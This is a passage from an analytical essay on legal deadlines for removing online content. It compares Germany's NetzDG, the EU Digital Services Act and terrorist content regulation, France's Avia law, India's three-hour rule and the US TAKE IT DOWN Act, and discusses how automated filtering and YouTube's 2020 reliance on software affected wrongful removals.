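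They also compared Germany as a whole with a weighted average of 21 other countries whose earlier hate-crime figures had followed a similar path. By this estimate, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than it would have had without the law. This comparison is weaker than the one between municipalities, because anything else that changed in Germany around the end of 2017 could have contributed to the difference. But even a fraction of 250 would be a substantial benefit, and critics of short deadlines should take it into account.

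However, when Griffin interviewed representatives of seven German organisations that campaign against online hate and work with its victims, they thought the NetzDG had done little to make hate rarer or less visible. People who see abuse constantly may not notice a fall of 5% or 10%. Some of the representatives also said that people organised hate campaigns on smaller platforms, which the law did not cover.

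Neither team could measure over-removal, because both collected only tweets that were still online. Andres and Slivko argue that their results do not point to it. They found no change in tweets on other subjects, and the fall on migration and religion came mostly from moderately hateful tweets, not the worst ones, which they read as a sign that users had softened their language. I find this only partly convincing. If a platform wrongly removed harsh but lawful tweets about migration, that would also lower the average on that subject, leave other subjects unchanged, and have the biggest effect in the middle of the scale, where many lawful tweets would sit. The data would also look the same if users softened lawful criticism of migration policy for fear of losing their accounts.

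Jiménez Durán and colleagues have better evidence against a broad silencing effect. The most toxic users did not tweet less after the law, and they tweeted more about refugees. The number of people using the four platforms that the law covered first also rose by about 8% relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, and to the same sites in other countries. But these totals are too coarse to reveal individual wrongful removals. Twitter removed at least 50,000 tweets after complaints in 2018. Even if most of them had been lawful, their loss would hardly have shown among everything Germans posted that year. The researchers say that the policy implications are "not entirely obvious", because harm to free speech is harder to measure than hate crime. In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), Müller and Schwarz accept that removing posts may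 distort online debate, and recommend clear, narrow rules.

### Comments that vanished

Critics of the NetzDG could most readily cite a study that did include deleted material, The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). Researchers monitored 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and news media in Germany, France and Sweden. For two weeks in each country, in June and July 2023, they downloaded the comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 disappeared. Lawyers from each country then judged samples of the deleted comments against national criminal law.

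| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Deleted comments judged legal | Legal comments deleted per 10,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 58 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 44 |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 110 |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 1,133 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 385 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 633 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. More than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion without insults. The Future of Free Speech suggests that the very high share of legal comments among those deleted in Germany could be due to platforms removing too much to avoid fines under the NetzDG.

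The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell who had deleted a comment. It may have been the person who wrote it, perhaps to correct a typing error, or the staff of the politician or newspaper that ran the page. Neither had any duty under the NetzDG to delete it. When the platform deleted a comment, it was usually enforcing its own rules, which ban spam and many kinds of lawful abuse. Meta reported that it had found between 89% and 95% of the content it acted on in mid-2023 before any user complained.

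Sweden had no law like the NetzDG, and about 95% of the deleted comments there were legal too. Denmark had no such law either, and an earlier Danish study with a similar method found that about 99% of the deleted comments on five media pages were legal, the same share as on German YouTube. It therefore seems normal for a high share of deleted comments to be legal wherever platforms and page owners moderate discussions.

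The remaining gap between Germany and Sweden is also hard to interpret. If the NetzDG had discouraged people from posting illegal comments, there would have been fewer of them to delete, and the legal share of deletions would have risen. A higher legal share could therefore reflect either success or over-removal. Differences in criminal law and in the choice of pages also affect the comparison. Several large Swedish news outlets had closed their YouTube comments, so the researchers had to use smaller outlets. The rate of legal deletions in the last column is a little more informative, but it differs by platform. On YouTube, German users lost legal comments about three times as often as Swedish users. On Facebook, they lost them only slightly more often than Swedish users, and about half as often as French users.

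### Deadlines and the time courts take

Another criticism of the NetzDG is that it gave platforms only one day or seven to make difficult decisions. *Rushing to Judgment* (Mchangama, Alkiviadou and Mendiratta, 2021) compared the limits that governments set for platforms with the time national authorities took to decide hate speech cases. In cases that later reached the European Court of Human Rights, the average time from the alleged offence to the end of the first trial was 679 days in Germany, 421 days in France and 1,274 days in Austria. The average across all the countries was 778 days.

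Mchangama and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and note that criminal courts can send people to prison while platforms only remove posts. The count also begins on the day of the offence, so it includes the time before anyone told the police, the investigation, and months of waiting for a hearing. In the one British case in their sample, 393 days passed between the offence and the verdict, but the average time from first hearing to verdict in national data was 35 days. Cases that reach the European Court are also likely to be unusually hard. The 679-day figure is evidence that legal systems are slow, but it isn't a measure of how long a judge needs to assess a post.

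They propose that platforms should have to remove content only when an independent judicial body orders it, and that the procedures for obtaining such orders should be faster. The simulation by Truong and colleagues suggests that without faster procedures, the orders would come far too late to limit how many people saw a post.

The French Constitutional Council raised a more telling objection in June 2020, when it struck down the central provisions of the Avia law. One of these gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts after a user's complaint. The Council objected to the short deadline in combination with other features of the law. Platforms would have to judge every complaint without a court, including legally difficult ones, and they risked a penalty from the first failure. The Council reasoned that together these rules would encourage platforms to remove whatever users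 reported. The German law had the same 24-hour deadline but punished only systemic failure, and its removal figures show that platforms came nowhere near removing everything users reported.

### Why the Digital Services Act has no fixed deadline

The EU's general law, the Digital Services Act, became fully applicable in February 2024 and displaced most of the NetzDG, but it did not adopt the German time limits. It requires a platform to decide on users' notices "in a timely manner". To keep its immunity for what users post, a platform must act "expeditiously" once it knows that something is illegal. The word "expeditiously" comes from the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000.

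The act sets no fixed deadline mainly because it covers such a wide range of content. Illegal content includes death threats, counterfeit handbags and defamatory restaurant reviews, and any single limit would be too slow for the threats or too fast for the reviews. The act's preamble says that the proper speed depends on the type of content and the urgency, and that platforms should act without delay when someone's life or safety is threatened, for example. Legislators also knew of the concern that fast removal leads platforms to take down more lawful posts by mistake. The act puts more weight on procedure, letting both the person who complained about a post and the person who wrote it contest a decision inside the platform and then before an outside dispute body.

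Early results are not encouraging for people who report illegal posts. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 by reporting illegal content. According to a summary by the foundation Stiftung Mercator, many of the reported posts stayed up, disputes took a long time and internal complaint systems often worked badly. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports the latest monitoring of the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, a set of company promises now part of the act's framework. Platforms removed 60.6% of the posts that monitors reported in 2025, down from about 64% in 2022, and fewer of the removals were fast.

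There is too little evidence to blame the missing deadline for this. A fall of three or four percentage points over three years is small, and several platforms changed their approach to moderation in the same period. HateAid's findings also concern failures that a deadline would not fix, such as poor automated decisions. But a vague duty is harder to enforce. An official enforcing the NetzDG could count the complaints a platform had left unanswered after seven days, whereas under the Digital Services Act the official has to argue about whether, say, nine days was timely for that sort of post.

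### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The United States has set a fixed deadline for one narrow category of content, intimate images. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has given platforms 48 hours to remove these images after a valid request, whether they are real or made with AI. The request must include a signed statement of good faith and a way for the platform to contact the sender.

A moderator handling such a request has an easier job than one applying the German law on insult or defamation. The moderator can usually tell whether a picture is intimate, but not whether the person in it agreed to its publication, so the platform will mostly have to take the complainant's word. This helps genuine victims, who would struggle to prove that they never consented, but a false request may look exactly like a true one. Someone could use a false request against lawful pornography or a newsworthy photograph.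 The act's criminal offence exempts images that are a matter of public concern, but its removal duty does not.

The duty to look for identical copies means victims don't have to send a new request each time somebody reposts the picture. Echikson and Knodt criticised the NetzDG for lacking this duty, which an earlier draft had included. But if the first request was false, the platform removes every matching copy, including those posted by people who had a right to share the image.

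American copyright law offers an obvious model for correcting mistaken removals. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a user whose upload has been removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform must normally restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant goes to court. A complainant who knowingly misrepresents the facts can be liable for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither provision. There is a reasonable case for leaving out the counter-notice, because an abuser could use it to restore the images unless the victim sued. The lack of a penalty for knowingly false requests is harder to defend, because such a penalty would not create that risk.

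It is too early to say how often either kind of error occurs. The Federal Trade Commission has sent warning letters to companies about the new duty, but these do not show how many victims the law has helped. The act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse, so it will not automatically produce figures like Germany's, which were themselves imperfect. Existing research on the wider trade cannot fill the gap either. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* appeared in February 2026, three months before the removal duty began, so its findings do not cover the effect of the 48-hour limit.

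The best evidence that a legal duty can help victims comes from an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) that predates the act. For the 2024 study *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who did not exist. They reported half through X's form for non-consensual nudity, which rested on the company's own policy, and half as copyright infringements. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

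The platform and the kind of picture were the same, so the type of complaint almost certainly caused the difference. A company that ignores a copyright notice can lose its immunity and face large damages, but nobody could penalise X for neglecting its own nudity policy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives complaints about intimate images legal force closer to that of copyright notices, which could greatly help people whose pictures are circulating.

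X acted on the copyright complaints in about a day, although copyright law only requires platforms to act "expeditiously" and sets no number of hours. The experiment therefore does not show that the 48-hour limit is needed for fast removal. It also does not suggest that X examined the claims with much care. American law generally gives no copyright in images made entirely by a machine, so all 25 successful complaints may have been legally unfounded.

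## Laws under which an authority decides first

Under the EU's terrorist content regulation, a public authority judges a post and orders its removal before the platform's one-hour deadline begins. This should spare platforms from having to judge many posts quickly themselves, a major cause of over-removal under complaint-triggered laws. Platforms have carried out nearly all the orders, and formal challenges have been rare. But authorities send platforms more than fifty informal requests for every order, and preparing an order can take far longer than the hour the platform gets to obey it.

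### From detection to challenge

In the Netherlands, an independent agency called the ATKM issues the orders. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026) covers the agency's work from September 2023 to June 2026. (WODC is the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry.)

ATKM analysts search by hand because the agency has no automated detection tools. Suppose one finds a video praising a past attack. Several people at the agency normally assess whether an item is terrorist content as the European Union defines it, and they explicitly consider freedom of expression. The definition covers material that incites people to commit terrorist offences, recruits them for an offence or a terrorist group, teaches them to make or use weapons for an attack, or threatens one. Glorifying a past attack can count as incitement if it creates a danger that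 someone will commit another. Material shared for journalism, teaching, art, research or countering terrorism is exempt, so the same video could be terrorist content on a supporter's channel and lawful in a news report.

The agency then asks the police whether the video is part of a criminal or intelligence investigation, since an order could alert a suspect. If the police do not object, the ATKM fills in the EU's standard form with its reasons, the exact web address and instructions for challenging the order. The order must be in a language the platform has chosen, as Malta Police Force's *Annex I Removal Order* (2026) states. The ATKM can also temporarily forbid the platform to tell the user about the removal, for reasons of public security.

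The hour starts when the platform receives the order. The platform can't refuse on the grounds that it thinks the video is lawful, but if its own rules allow the video, it may limit the block to the EU. Afterwards, the platform or the user can ask the authority in the platform's home state to review the order. They can also go to court, but only in the country whose authority issued the order. If German police ordered the removal of a Spanish user's video, the user would have to sue in Germany.

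In many countries the authority is a police force. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, issue orders without needing a judge's approval, according to *Combating terrorism* (2025), an article on the German technology news site heise online. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that courts take part in only a small number of member states. Elsewhere, police, intelligence services, prosecutors, media regulators or other administrative bodies decide.

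### Why most requests are referrals

A referral is a non-binding notice from an authority asking a platform to check content against the platform's own rules. Referrals existed before the regulation, which neither governs nor forbids them. The European Commission published its evaluation of the regulation, COM(2026) 643, in November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), the evaluation records more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, and almost 190,000 referrals. Orders were less than 2% of the combined total.

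Germany's figures show how the two tools work together. They come from the heise online article, heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) and the annual *Transparency Report* (2026) of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible for fining platforms under the regulation.

| Year | Referrals by the BKA | Share followed by removal | Removal orders by the BKA |
|---|---|---|---|
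| 2023 | 7,240 | 78.6% | 249 |
| 2024 | 17,045 | 87.4% | 482 |
| 2025 | 29,792 | 93.2% | 245 |

The BKA usually sends a referral first. If the BKA considers the material terrorist content, it checks after two working days whether the platform has removed it and issues an order if necessary. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall in orders in 2025 to platforms removing more material after referrals.

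Officials told FRA that referrals are quicker to prepare. An order needs a statement of reasons that could survive a court challenge, and in some countries a second authority must approve it, but a referral needs neither. Referrals can also cover material that breaks a platform's rules without meeting the legal definition of terrorist content. Platforms usually respond within 24 hours, which officials find acceptable. Half of the platform employees FRA interviewed also preferred referrals, and others said that the one-hour deadline for orders made over-removal more likely.

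The legal safeguards apply only to orders. After a referral, the user has no right to a review by a second authority, and governments do not have to publish how many referrals they send. A referral also leaves the decision to the platform, much as a complaint-triggered law does, except that the complaint comes from the police.

How voluntary that decision is depends on what a platform expects to happen if it refuses. Several officials told FRA that platforms had become more responsive because they knew an order could follow, and some saw this as the purpose of the regulation. A platform that receives two orders within a year also risks a formal finding that it is "exposed to terrorist content", which obliges it to take further measures, possibly including automated detection. Staff at a small company may decide it is safer to accept the police's judgment than to review the post themselves.

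The German figures suggest that this threat is often weaker than it sounds. In 2025, platforms left up the material in about 2,020 of the BKA's referrals. The BKA issued 245 orders, some without a prior referral, so at most one in eight of those referrals could have led to an order. Many of the rest concerned material that was criminal but not terrorist, or companies outside the EU that are hard to reach. But a platform may not know whether the referral it has received is likely to lead to an order.

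The Netherlands is one of the few member states that use only orders. The Dutch evaluators recommend that the government examine whether the ATKM should also send referrals, because referrals would save time and give platforms longer to respond. They acknowledge the objection that referrals would shift decisions from a public authority to private companies.

### Compliance and mistakes

Platforms obey nearly all removal orders. According to the Commission, they had removed the content in 92% of cases as of April 2025. In the Netherlands, the ATKM issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and platforms carried out almost all of them within the hour. In Germany, platforms carried out 95.9% of orders in 2024 and 99.2% in 2025. Neither country fined a platform for disobeying an order in those two years.

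Most experience with orders comes from the Netherlands and Germany. WODC estimates that the Netherlands issued around 20% of all orders in the EU in 2024 and 2025, which implies an EU total of about 1,650. Germany's BKA issued 727 in the same period, so the Dutch and German authorities together issued nearly two-thirds.

High compliance shows that platforms that receive orders can usually meet the one-hour deadline, but it doesn't show whether the orders were correct. Six of Germany's 245 orders in 2025 drew an objection, and the BKA withdrew all six. If those were the only mistakes, the error rate would be 2.4%, which is low for decisions about incitement and glorification. The rate could be much higher, because a wrong order that nobody contested would not be counted as a mistake. The regulator does not explain the withdrawals, so the BKA may have withdrawn some of the six orders because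 of a formal defect, not because the content was lawful.

The Dutch evaluators found no sign of systematic over-removal. They cite the ATKM's careful procedure, and especially the fact that about three-quarters of the content its staff flag never leads to an order. Some of that content is extreme or worrying but does not clearly meet the legal definition, and some has disappeared before the ATKM can act because the platform or another country's authority has already dealt with it. The evaluation does not count the two groups separately, so the figure does not show how often the agency decides that flagged material is lawful.

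Nobody had appealed against a Dutch order by June 2026, so, as the evaluators stress, no court had examined how the ATKM interprets the law. The evaluators relied on documents, 28 interviews, workshops and comparisons with Germany, Ireland and Sweden. These methods could reveal a careless procedure but would probably miss an occasional wrong order against a user who never complained.

FRA looked for court challenges in all 27 member states and found none by the end of 2024. Officials it interviewed said this is because they order the removal only of obvious terrorist content, whose authors would hardly go to court to defend it. That is plausible for Islamic State propaganda videos, but users rarely contest removals of any kind, and here they face extra obstacles. A platform may wait for the user to ask before giving reasons, and some platforms apparently tell users nothing useful. Users also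 gain little if a foreign court takes months to restore a political comment about this week's news.

Review by a second authority has not reliably provided an outside check on these orders. Officials whose countries had issued or reviewed cross-border orders told FRA that no reviewer had ever overturned one. German officials assessed 28 orders from abroad in 2025 and disputed none. Some reviewers check every order, but others trust their foreign colleagues. One said, "I don't always open the file to see the content." An order may therefore go undisputed without anyone outside the issuing authority examining it.

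### Experiences with the one-hour limit

FRA interviewed 62 people between July 2024 and January 2025, including officials, platform employees, academics and members of civil society groups. The agency says that they are not a representative sample, and their accounts cannot show how often a problem occurs, but the accounts do help explain what platforms do during the hour.

One company always removes the content first and reviews it afterwards. Another said it would remove the content within minutes. Some large platforms try to assess the content before acting, but an employee at one of them said they often needed to ask the authority for an explanation and had to remove the post before the answer came. These practices comply with the regulation, which does not require a platform to check whether the authority was right. As a result, an authority's mistake will usually take effect, even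 when someone at the platform has noticed it.

According to experts from civil society and academia, authorities sometimes collect several items before sending the orders together, leaving the platform one hour to deal with the whole batch. If officials can wait to send a batch, the content was probably not urgent enough to need a one-hour limit. Some officials also told FRA that they would accept removal within 24 hours, and some had seen delays ranging from 15 minutes to a couple of days.

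The one-hour deadline is hardest for small companies. A large platform has staff on duty at night and on public holidays, whereas a company with two employees may receive an order while both are asleep. "Everything under 24 hours is very unlikely to be handled by startups," one platform employee told FRA. Authorities must normally give a company advance notice explaining the procedure before its first order, but the company still needs someone on duty when the order arrives. To accommodate small companies, some authorities send them referrals instead of orders. By the end of 2023 only 13 companies had received an order, and large social media platforms still receive most orders. The high compliance rates are therefore weak evidence of how a small company would cope.

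Most of the orders also target jihadist content. Europol, the EU's police agency, told FRA that about 84% of the orders sent through its system up to March 2025 targeted jihadist content and about 13% right-wing extremist content. Jihadists were responsible for 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, or 41%, and those attacks were the deadliest. The gap between 84% and 41% does not prove bias, because the number of attacks is a poor guide to how much illegal content each movement publishes.

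The imbalance also arises because officials rely on international lists of terrorist organisations, which contain few right-wing groups, and find jihadist propaganda easier to identify than right-wing memes and jokes. But it means that any mistakes authorities make will mainly affect Muslims and Arabic speakers. Officials acknowledged that Arabic is hard to assess because meanings vary with context and dialect. Several interviewees also said that orders increased after the attacks of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and that most of the additional orders targeted pro-Palestinian content. Sympathy for victims is particularly hard to tell from support for a terrorist group in that setting.

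### The delay before the order

The Dutch evaluators conclude that the main difficulty is the time before an order, when the ATKM has to complete its legal assessment, its paperwork and the check with the police. Terrorist content can stay online during this time. The deadline applies to the platform but not to the authority's work, which is the slowest part of the process.

Under the German procedure, if the BKA sends a referral on a Friday afternoon and the platform ignores it, the check after two working days falls on the following Tuesday. By then the post has been up for about four days since the police found it, and for an unknown time before that. The platform then has one hour to remove it. A 24-hour limit would add at most 23 hours to those four days.

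In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, most of the benefit of fast removal came from acting within the first day. A one-hour limit can help a lot when an authority finds a video within minutes of an attack and immediately orders its removal. In 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed his attack, and FRA's interviewees from every group agreed that footage like this needs very fast removal. The difference between one hour and 24 matters much less for a propaganda video that officials find after a week and assess for another day. The ATKM could probably save more time by improving detection and speeding up the police check. The evaluators recommend automated detection tools, partly so the agency can find content outside office hours.

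Careful assessment is also the most likely reason for the apparent lack of over-removal, and a shorter deadline for the authority would make such assessment harder. If the ATKM had to decide within an hour of finding a video, its staff would face the same difficulty as a platform moderator under the NetzDG. They could skip the second reviewer or the police check, or drop every case that needed thought.

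A regulator that could order the withdrawal of an AI model would probably need even longer to prepare an order. An ATKM analyst can judge a video largely by watching it and looking at who posted it, but the regulator would need evidence from the developer to establish what a model had done and why.

### France's one-hour duty

The Avia law, passed by the French parliament in 2020, would have let an administrative authority, in practice the police, order a website or hosting company to remove terrorist content or images of child sexual abuse within one hour. Anyone who failed to obey would have risked a year in prison and a fine of €250,000. On 18 June 2020, before the law's removal duties took effect, the Constitutional Council struck down both the one-hour duty and the 24-hour duty for users' complaints.

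The Council objected to the 24-hour duty partly because platforms had to judge complaints themselves. Under the one-hour duty, the authority alone judged whether content was illegal, and the Council objected to this too. The law did not limit orders to manifestly illegal content. An appeal did not suspend the order, and no company could obtain a court ruling within an hour. A company that disagreed with the authority therefore had to remove the content anyway or risk a criminal conviction. The Council held that the duty disproportionately restricted freedom of expression.

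The EU regulation also gives a platform one hour to comply, without time for a judge to examine the order first. Even so, in August 2022 the Council upheld the law that applies the regulation in France. Under that law, the police must send their orders to an independent expert at the media regulator, who can take a doubtful one to court, and an administrative court must rule on a challenge within 72 hours. The EU regulation also requires reasons for each order and has no automatic prison sentence. The one-hour limit was the same in both cases, so the Council's change of position must have had more to do with these safeguards and its limited power to review EU law. Its two decisions suggest that a very short deadline is easier to justify when someone independent can check the order soon afterwards.

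### India's three hours

India cut its limit from 36 hours to three in February 2026. That is still longer than the EU's limit, but India's rule covers a much wider range of content. A government notice can target unlawful material including threats to public order, defamation and contempt of court, as well as terrorism. Officials may be no better able than moderators to judge defamation.

Under amendments that took effect in November 2025, only senior officials can send these notices. A civil servant must normally hold at least the rank of joint secretary, and a police officer must be at least a deputy inspector general with special authorisation. The notice must give its legal basis, its reasons and the exact web address. A higher-ranking official reviews the notices once a month. These requirements should prevent some careless notices, but government officials both write and review them.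 A post can also be down for weeks before the monthly review.

The government sometimes has an interest in the posts it is judging. In February 2025, when the limit was still 36 hours, the railway ministry told X to remove more than 200 links to videos of a deadly crush at New Delhi's main station. The ministry said the footage was distressing and breached ethical norms. It was also responsible for the station, and the videos were evidence of what happened there. A platform with 36 hours had time to consult lawyers or ask the ministry to narrow its request. Both are much harder to do in three hours, particularly at night.

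X challenged the government's power to send such notices, and the online portal it uses for them, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025. The later cases in Delhi mainly concern the duty to block copies automatically, not the three-hour limit.

India's rule illustrates why an authority's decision may not make a short deadline safe. As in the EU, the platform no longer has to judge the content. But if an official sends a notice about lawful criticism of the government, a shorter deadline only means the platform removes the criticism sooner.

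### How an order moves the decision

The threshold formula used earlier helps explain why orders and complaints have such different effects. After an order, a platform risks a penalty for disobedience even if it thinks the post is lawful, so its opinion of the post hardly affects the calculation, and it will normally comply.

Having an authority decide first protects lawful posts, because a platform with more complaints than it can read may remove the unread posts as a precaution. A platform that receives 25 orders removes only those 25 posts, and it loses lawful ones only where an order was wrong. The authority issuing the orders had time to investigate and faced no fine for leaving a post up. If the ATKM had sent platforms everything its staff flagged, the platforms would have had to judge all the borderline material themselves.

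But the platform no longer acts as an independent check on the authority's decision. One of FRA's interviewees warned that officials may assume platforms will catch their mistakes, while platforms assume the officials know best. If an authority orders a removal by mistake or for political reasons, platforms under an order-triggered law will still carry it out quickly and almost without exception.

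An independent check before the order would help most, because challenges afterwards are slow and rare. In some member states a second authority has to approve each order, though FRA found that this works only if that authority has the expertise and information to disagree. FRA also proposes letting a platform with well-founded doubts contest an order before removing the content. This would slow some removals, and a platform could abuse it to obstruct the authorities. The platform could hide the content while an independent body decided, which would limit the harm from wrongly removing legal content or leaving illegal content up.

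The deadline could also vary with the urgency of the content. An authority could keep the one-hour limit for footage of an attack in progress and allow 24 hours for an old propaganda video, which is roughly what some officials already tolerate. The European Commission (2026) has said it will consider revising the regulation based on its evaluation.

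## How deadlines lead to automated filtering

A platform that has to act within hours can use software in two ways. It can have software handle the complaints or orders its reviewers have no time for. The platform with 1,000 complaints and staff for 300, for example, could run a program on the other 700 instead of removing all those posts unread. A platform can also screen everything its users upload, so that fewer unlawful posts appear and fewer complaints or orders start a deadline. Screening uploads puts many more lawful posts at risk of removal, because the software examines every post, including the great majority that nobody would have complained about.

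### Fingerprints and classifiers

Fingerprint matching, or hash matching, finds copies of known material. Once someone decides that a video is unlawful, a program computes a short code from it, called a hash, and stores the hash in a database. The program then computes a hash for each new upload and compares it with the stored ones. The simplest hashes change completely if the uploader alters a single pixel, so platforms also use hashes that stay similar when someone crops or compresses the file.

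Platforms remove matches automatically, including altered copies, according to FRA. Some also share their codes through a database run by an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Matching is fast and good at identifying copies, but it can't distinguish a supporter's upload from a news report. If the original decision was wrong, the software also repeats the mistake with every copy, possibly on several platforms. A simple list of blocked terms led to a similar mistake at Meta. The list included the hashtag #AlAqsa because it resembled the name of a terrorist organisation, so Meta hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

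No fingerprint exists for new material, so platforms use classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples. People label many past posts as, say, terrorist or harmless, and the program looks for patterns that distinguish the two groups. It then scores each new post, for instance between 0 and 1, and the platform acts on posts that score above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more unlawful posts but also more lawful ones.

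A platform with two cut-offs might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest up. A short deadline mainly affects the middle group. If no reviewer is free before the deadline, the platform has to either remove those posts or leave them up without a human decision. If it faces penalties only for leaving posts up, it will probably remove them.

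Classifiers make more mistakes with some kinds of material than others. FRA's interviewees said that text and speech carry the highest risk of false positives, because the tools often miss context and confuse sarcasm or historical references with real calls to violence. The tools also perform worse in languages with little training data or many dialects. A review that Meta commissioned of its conduct during the May 2021 crisis in Israel and Palestine found that the company had removed too much Arabic content, and its classifier appeared to have higher error rates for Palestinian Arabic. FRA's earlier research found that tools for detecting offensive speech easily overreact to words such as "Muslim" or "Jew".

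### The same classifier on complaints and on all uploads

Even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if nearly all the posts it examines are lawful. Suppose one catches 95% of unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. If a platform uses it on 1,000 complaints, of which 200 are valid, it flags 198 posts, 8 of them lawful. If the platform uses it on a million uploads, of which 1,000 are unlawful, it flags 10,940 posts, 9,990 of them lawful.

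| | 1,000 complaints | 1,000,000 uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful posts | 200 | 1,000 |
| Lawful posts | 800 | 999,000 |
| Unlawful posts flagged (95%) | 190 | 950 |
| Lawful posts flagged (1%) | 8 | 9,990 |
| Total flagged | 198 | 10,940 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, with the same 1% chance of wrongly flagging a lawful post. But the uploads contain so many more lawful posts that 1% of them far outnumber the unlawful ones. Users who report posts have already done much of the sorting, even if most of their complaints are invalid. A platform that tests a classifier on complaints and then applies it to all uploads could therefore badly underestimate how many lawful posts it will remove.

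The 96% figure is probably too high for real complaints. Lawful posts that people report are often harsh or borderline, so they are harder for a classifier to distinguish from unlawful posts than holiday photographs are. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, it would flag 80 lawful posts, and 70% of its flags would be right, which is still much better than 9%.

A classifier whose flags are mostly wrong can still be very useful if people check the flagged posts. At 20 seconds a post, reviewers would need about 61 hours to check the 10,940 flagged uploads, compared with more than 5,500 hours to check all one million. The classifier saves about 99% of the work but misses 50 unlawful posts. The 9,990 wrong flags do little damage if the posts stay up until a reviewer has looked at them.

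Human checks are often weaker than this suggests. FRA's interviewees said that outsourced moderators may have only 10 to 20 seconds for each item and a quota for how many doubtful cases they can pass to specialists. A moderator who has used up the quota may click "remove" instead. Checks can also come too late. One interviewee said that during high-risk events, such as public protests, a platform removed everything its tools flagged and reviewed it afterwards, sometimes up to 24 hours later, when the protest may already be over.

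### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020 the pandemic created a natural experiment, because researchers could compare YouTube's removals before and after it sent reviewers home. People had normally checked many of the videos that YouTube's software flagged. With fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, or let the software remove more videos without a check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option, knowing that the software would remove some videos that broke no rules.

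The table combines figures from four reports. Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video, covers the last quarter of 2019. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports removals for the first half of 2020, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reports the appeals. The 2022 figures come from Google (2022), YouTube's owner.

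| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% | 4 |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 5.6 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 14 |
| Jul–Sep 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 5 |

YouTube's removals doubled in the second quarter of 2020, as did the share of appeals that succeeded, and the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled. The last quarter of 2019 is a better baseline than the first quarter of 2020, because YouTube was already warning users about the change in March.

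The number of wrong removals is harder to estimate, because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals and presumably appealed more often when they had a good case. If every removal that nobody appealed was correct, YouTube wrongly removed about 161,000 videos that quarter. If those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number was about 5.7 million. The true number is probably between the two. YouTube had also mostly stopped giving users a "strike", a formal warning, for videos removed without human review. This was fairer to users, but it gave them less reason to appeal.

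YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. This is consistent with the base-rate example, in which most flags on uploads are wrong. Without the reviewers, YouTube would have removed some of those videos.

The company also deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where its removals more than tripled. Missing a harmful video on these subjects can do especially serious damage, so a lower cut-off for removal is easier to defend. But the wrongful removals included harmless dares and challenges that the software classified as dangerous to children.

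Fast automated removal also had the benefit of taking down many videos before more than a few people had seen them. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44% of the videos YouTube removed that quarter had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. People rarely report a video that nobody has seen, so a deadline that starts with a complaint could not have achieved this. However, the figures include lawful videos, whose makers lost the chance to reach an audience.

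By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said people were needed for nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment (Tubefilter, 2020). Two years later, removals had returned to their earlier level and only 11% of appeals succeeded. In March 2025, Google's transparency report showed later figures of 72,301 reinstatements from 482,453 appeals, or 15%. Better software, different rules and a different mix of videos could each explain part of the improvement, so it can't all be attributed to the reviewers' return.

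YouTube's experience shows what can happen when a platform automates without enough people to check the results. It doesn't show that a legal deadline has the same effect, since no new deadline caused the change. A platform under a permanent deadline can hire more reviewers, but YouTube could hardly do that in the first months of a pandemic. A lack of reviewers also didn't force every company to remove more. Facebook sent many of its moderators home too but took a "strikingly different approach", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

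### "Specific measures" in the EU

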